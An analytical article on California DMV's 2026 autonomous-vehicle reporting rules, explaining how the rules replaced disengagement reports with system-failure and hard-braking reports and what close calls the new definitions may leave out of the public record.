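The reports contain little detail. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the permit type, date, time, latitude, longitude and cause. Companies enter the cause as one or more of nine numbers, which stand for software, hardware, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, lost communication, other emergencies and collisions. The regulation calls for a plain-language description that includes the type of software or hardware issue, but a "1" could mean either a frozen computer or a missed pedestrian.

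Like the old form, the current one has no column for how close the car came to hitting anything. Companies also no longer have to state who initiated a takeover, so even when one is reported, a reader may not be able to tell whether the driver caught the failure or the car raised an alert.

The DMV can request more information about any system failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data, camera footage, and the distances and speeds of nearby road users. This is much of what an engineer would need to start a replay. But the DMV gets this information only if it requests it, and companies can ask to keep business secrets out of public releases.

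### How the DMV came to drop disengagements

In 2024, the California Legislature considered a bill, *CA AB3061*, that would have extended disengagement reports to commercial service. One version would have required companies to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement, and any assault or harassment of a passenger or safety driver, as soon as they identified it. Another version covered only collisions and disengagements and would have required reports at least once a year. Both would have applied from July 31, 2025, but the bill did not become law.

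The DMV at first planned to expand the reports. Its April 2025 draft rules (California DMV, 2025) would have required monthly reports that gave the car's software version and a primary cause, chosen from fixed categories such as perception, prediction and motion planning. Researchers had spent years trying to recover such categories from the stock phrases in companies' reports.

The draft definition was very broad. It covered any switch out of automated mode when the test driver "determines it to be appropriate", except for planned tests and reaching the edge of the area where the system could operate. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV said that disengagements could reveal which situations on the road were difficult for a company's cars. It planned to discuss them with companies and use them when reviewing applications for driverless testing. It specifically wanted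 to see takeovers that a company had later judged unnecessary based on simulations.

The California DMV received 80 written comments on the draft, and 30 people spoke at a hearing in San Francisco on June 10, 2025. The companies that commented included Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Nuro and Aurora. According to the DMV's final explanation of the rules, the industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting".

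Companies argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all record similar events, in which the automated system stops driving. They said disengagements had the weakest connection to safety of the three, because drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons. They are right about routine takeovers, but their argument overlooks the most important kind of catch. When a car is about to turn into oncoming traffic, the automated system is still driving, but badly, and the test driver has to stop it.

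The DMV accepted the industry's argument. In December 2025 it published a revised draft that replaced disengagements with system failures, and gave the public 15 days to comment. The DMV wrote in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) that the change would give it a better view of safety-critical situations while avoiding reports of routine ones. A year after planning to collect more disengagement reports, the DMV wrote in its final explanation that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

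The DMV also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, even routine ones, but the rule's text in the California Code of Regulations was narrower. The description fits the DMV's April 2025 draft much better. If routine takeovers were the problem, the DMV could have kept the old definition, enforced it consistently, and added the draft's fixed categories and its rule about simulations.

In a letter about the revised draft, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) welcomed the switch to system failures but was still concerned about the overall increase in reporting. San Francisco's agencies, in comments published by the city's transportation agency (SFMTA), objected that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and dropped a requirement for a light or other external signal to show emergency workers whether the car was driving itself.

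In comments on the first draft, the city's agencies disputed the DMV's comparison of remote drivers to test drivers. SFMTA noted that a test driver can use their own senses to understand the road and respond if the system seems to be making an error. The new system failure reports at least cover takeovers by test drivers, who are best placed to notice such errors.

Consumer Attorneys of California and Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety also commented on the first draft, but the DMV says it removed disengagement reports in response to the industry's comments.

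Members of the public proposed a "strike system" that would record close calls and count them against a company if the evidence showed that its car had been unable to avoid the incident. The DMV rejected the idea because it did not want fixed numbers of events to trigger penalties. That objection is reasonable, but the department could have recorded close calls without penalizing companies for them.

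### Five takeovers under three definitions

The table compares the two definitions by showing whether a company would have to report each event as a disengagement or, since 2026, as a system failure.

| Takeover | Rule until April 2026 | April 2025 draft | Rule since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails, the car raises an alert and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The car starts to turn through too small a gap, with all its parts working | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
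| Another vehicle comes the wrong way down the car's lane and the driver swerves | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The car is passing a cyclist safely, but the driver is uneasy | No, though some companies reported such takeovers | Yes | No |
| The driver switches the system off at the end of a shift | No | Probably | No |

The second and third takeovers are the most likely to have prevented a crash, but they may now go unreported. A company must still report the sensor failure, even if it happened on an empty street and the car itself alerted the driver.

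The new rule probably doesn't cover the case of the wrong-way driver, because the automated system may be working properly. The template lists "actions of other road users" among its nine causes, but a company has to enter a cause only if the system failed. If the system had failed to detect the oncoming vehicle, the case would be as unclear as that of the misjudged gap.

The new rule does have an advantage: a driver who is uneasy near the cyclist can take over without adding to the company's count, which removes one reason to hesitate. Under the old rule, whether that takeover counted depended on how the company interpreted "safe operation", and under the April 2025 draft every such takeover would have counted.

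### Is a bad decision a system failure?

Suppose the car that misjudged the gap had accurate sensor data and no software crash, but predicted the oncoming traffic's speed slightly wrong and began to turn. A company could reasonably say that nothing malfunctioned. The car might also have driven well for the next hundred miles, so it is hard to say that anything prevented it from driving reliably "on a sustained basis".

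Another part of the regulation supports this narrow reading. Companies applying for driverless testing must describe a safety case that covers both functional safety and "safety of the intended function". Functional safety concerns hazards caused by malfunctions, while safety of the intended function concerns hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. The DMV evidently knew the difference, and its definition of a system failure uses the word "malfunction".

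There are also good arguments for a broader reading. The definition includes degraded performance, and turning into a gap that is too small is poor performance by ordinary standards. The DMV says it wants data on "safety-critical failures", so it would be strange to exclude an error that nearly caused a crash.

The template does not settle the question. The causes it lists include weather, construction and other road users, which suggests that a failure need not begin with a broken part. But these can also lead to a malfunction in the narrow sense, for example when heavy rain blocks a camera's view. "Software issue" could cover either a planning error or a program that stops running.

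The choice of reading could greatly affect the number of reports. Khan and colleagues summarize a study of 2021 filings in which 69 percent of disengagements came from systems that worked as built. If that share still holds and companies adopt the narrow reading, most of the errors they used to report could disappear from the record. A fall in the count would then be weak evidence that the cars had improved.

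Companies still judge their own cases. They used to decide whether a takeover was necessary for safety, and now they decide whether the system malfunctioned. If a sensor died, they can usually tell from the logs. If the car misjudged a gap in traffic, the answer depends on how the company defines "malfunction", and a company that wants a short report has a reason to define it narrowly. The DMV could remove much of the doubt by publishing a few worked examples.

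### Does the driver's braking count?

The hard-braking report might capture some of the missing takeovers. A company must report an event if the automated system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph). Braking at 5 meters per second squared for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 meters per second, so to meet the second condition the car would have to brake at 6 or keep braking for slightly longer.

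The rule applies to "any automated driving system braking event" in autonomous mode, which the regulation defines as the time when the automated system is driving. Once the test driver takes control, the car is in conventional mode, so the driver's own braking does not count, however hard it is. If the system brakes at 6 meters per second squared for 0.3 seconds and the driver then takes over and stops the car, the system has slowed it by only 1.8 meters per second, and the company has no braking event to report.

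An early takeover can therefore keep a dangerous event out of the braking data. In the example of the misjudged gap, the car had failed to brake, so the takeover might appear in none of the five reports unless a crash followed. The encounter with the wrong-way driver might appear if the automated system had braked hard before the test driver swerved.

When a braking event does qualify, the company must report what kind of object the system was braking for, how far away it was, and how quickly the gap was closing. The disengagement form never included this information. A reader can estimate the time to collision from the distance and closing speed. For example, if an object is 20 meters away and the gap is closing at 10 meters per second, the car has about two seconds. One option for the object type is "no recognized object", which could help identify false alarms.

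The California DMV based its original hard-braking threshold on research about human drivers. It cites a 2018 review in which thresholds clustered around 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) and a 2021 analysis in which 0.47 g worked best for identifying problematic drivers. A person who brakes hard has often noticed a hazard late. An automated system may notice immediately and brake hard because another car has cut in front of it, so a high count of hard-braking events doesn't necessarily mean it drives badly.

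Companies raised a similar concern about harmless events, and the DMV narrowed the rule from all public roads in the first draft to only those with speed limits of at least 35 mph in the final version. This leaves out many city streets, where cars encounter most pedestrians and cyclists.

Publishing the count could also give companies an incentive to reduce their number of hard-braking events. They can do this by making their cars anticipate hazards better, or by making the cars less willing to brake. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking shows how dangerous the second approach can be.

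California may also now have a record of errors that test drivers miss. Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the behavior as dangerous. An officer could report a test car that runs a red light while its driver does nothing, but not one whose driver brakes in time.

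### When does the new record begin?

The last annual disengagement reports were due on January 1, 2026, and covered testing up to November 30, 2025. The DMV abolished the reports before the next ones, covering the following twelve months, were due. Four of the five new reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, companies had to start on August 26, 2026. The fifth, the crash report, had no such delay.

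As a result, California appears to have no regular public record of takeovers for nearly nine months of testing. The DMV may still learn about some of them, because a company that applies to expand its driverless testing must report the system failures from the previous year. Those failures would be counted under the new definition, so the DMV could not simply add them to the old disengagement totals.

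The first system failure reports, covering the last days of August, should have reached the DMV by September 15. The October reports were due by November 16. The DMV does not appear to have published any of this data by early December 2026, and the regulation's section on system failures does not set a date for publishing it.

The new rules also extend beyond testing to companies in commercial service, which must submit data every quarter, according to Trucking Dive's report on the DMV's revised draft. This addresses part of what AB 3061 was meant to do, although driverless robotaxis have no test driver whose takeovers could be counted.

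Federal reports do not fill the gap, because NHTSA collects reports of crashes, and a takeover that prevents a crash leaves nothing to report. California may, however, receive data on some takeovers in other states. Companies testing heavy trucks can count part of their driving elsewhere toward the 500,000 miles they need before applying for a driverless permit, provided they give the DMV the same kinds of data it requires for tests in California, including system failures. The DMV could therefore learn that a test driver in Texas took over from a truck with a failed sensor, but it might have no record of a driver in San Francisco who stopped a car from turning into traffic.
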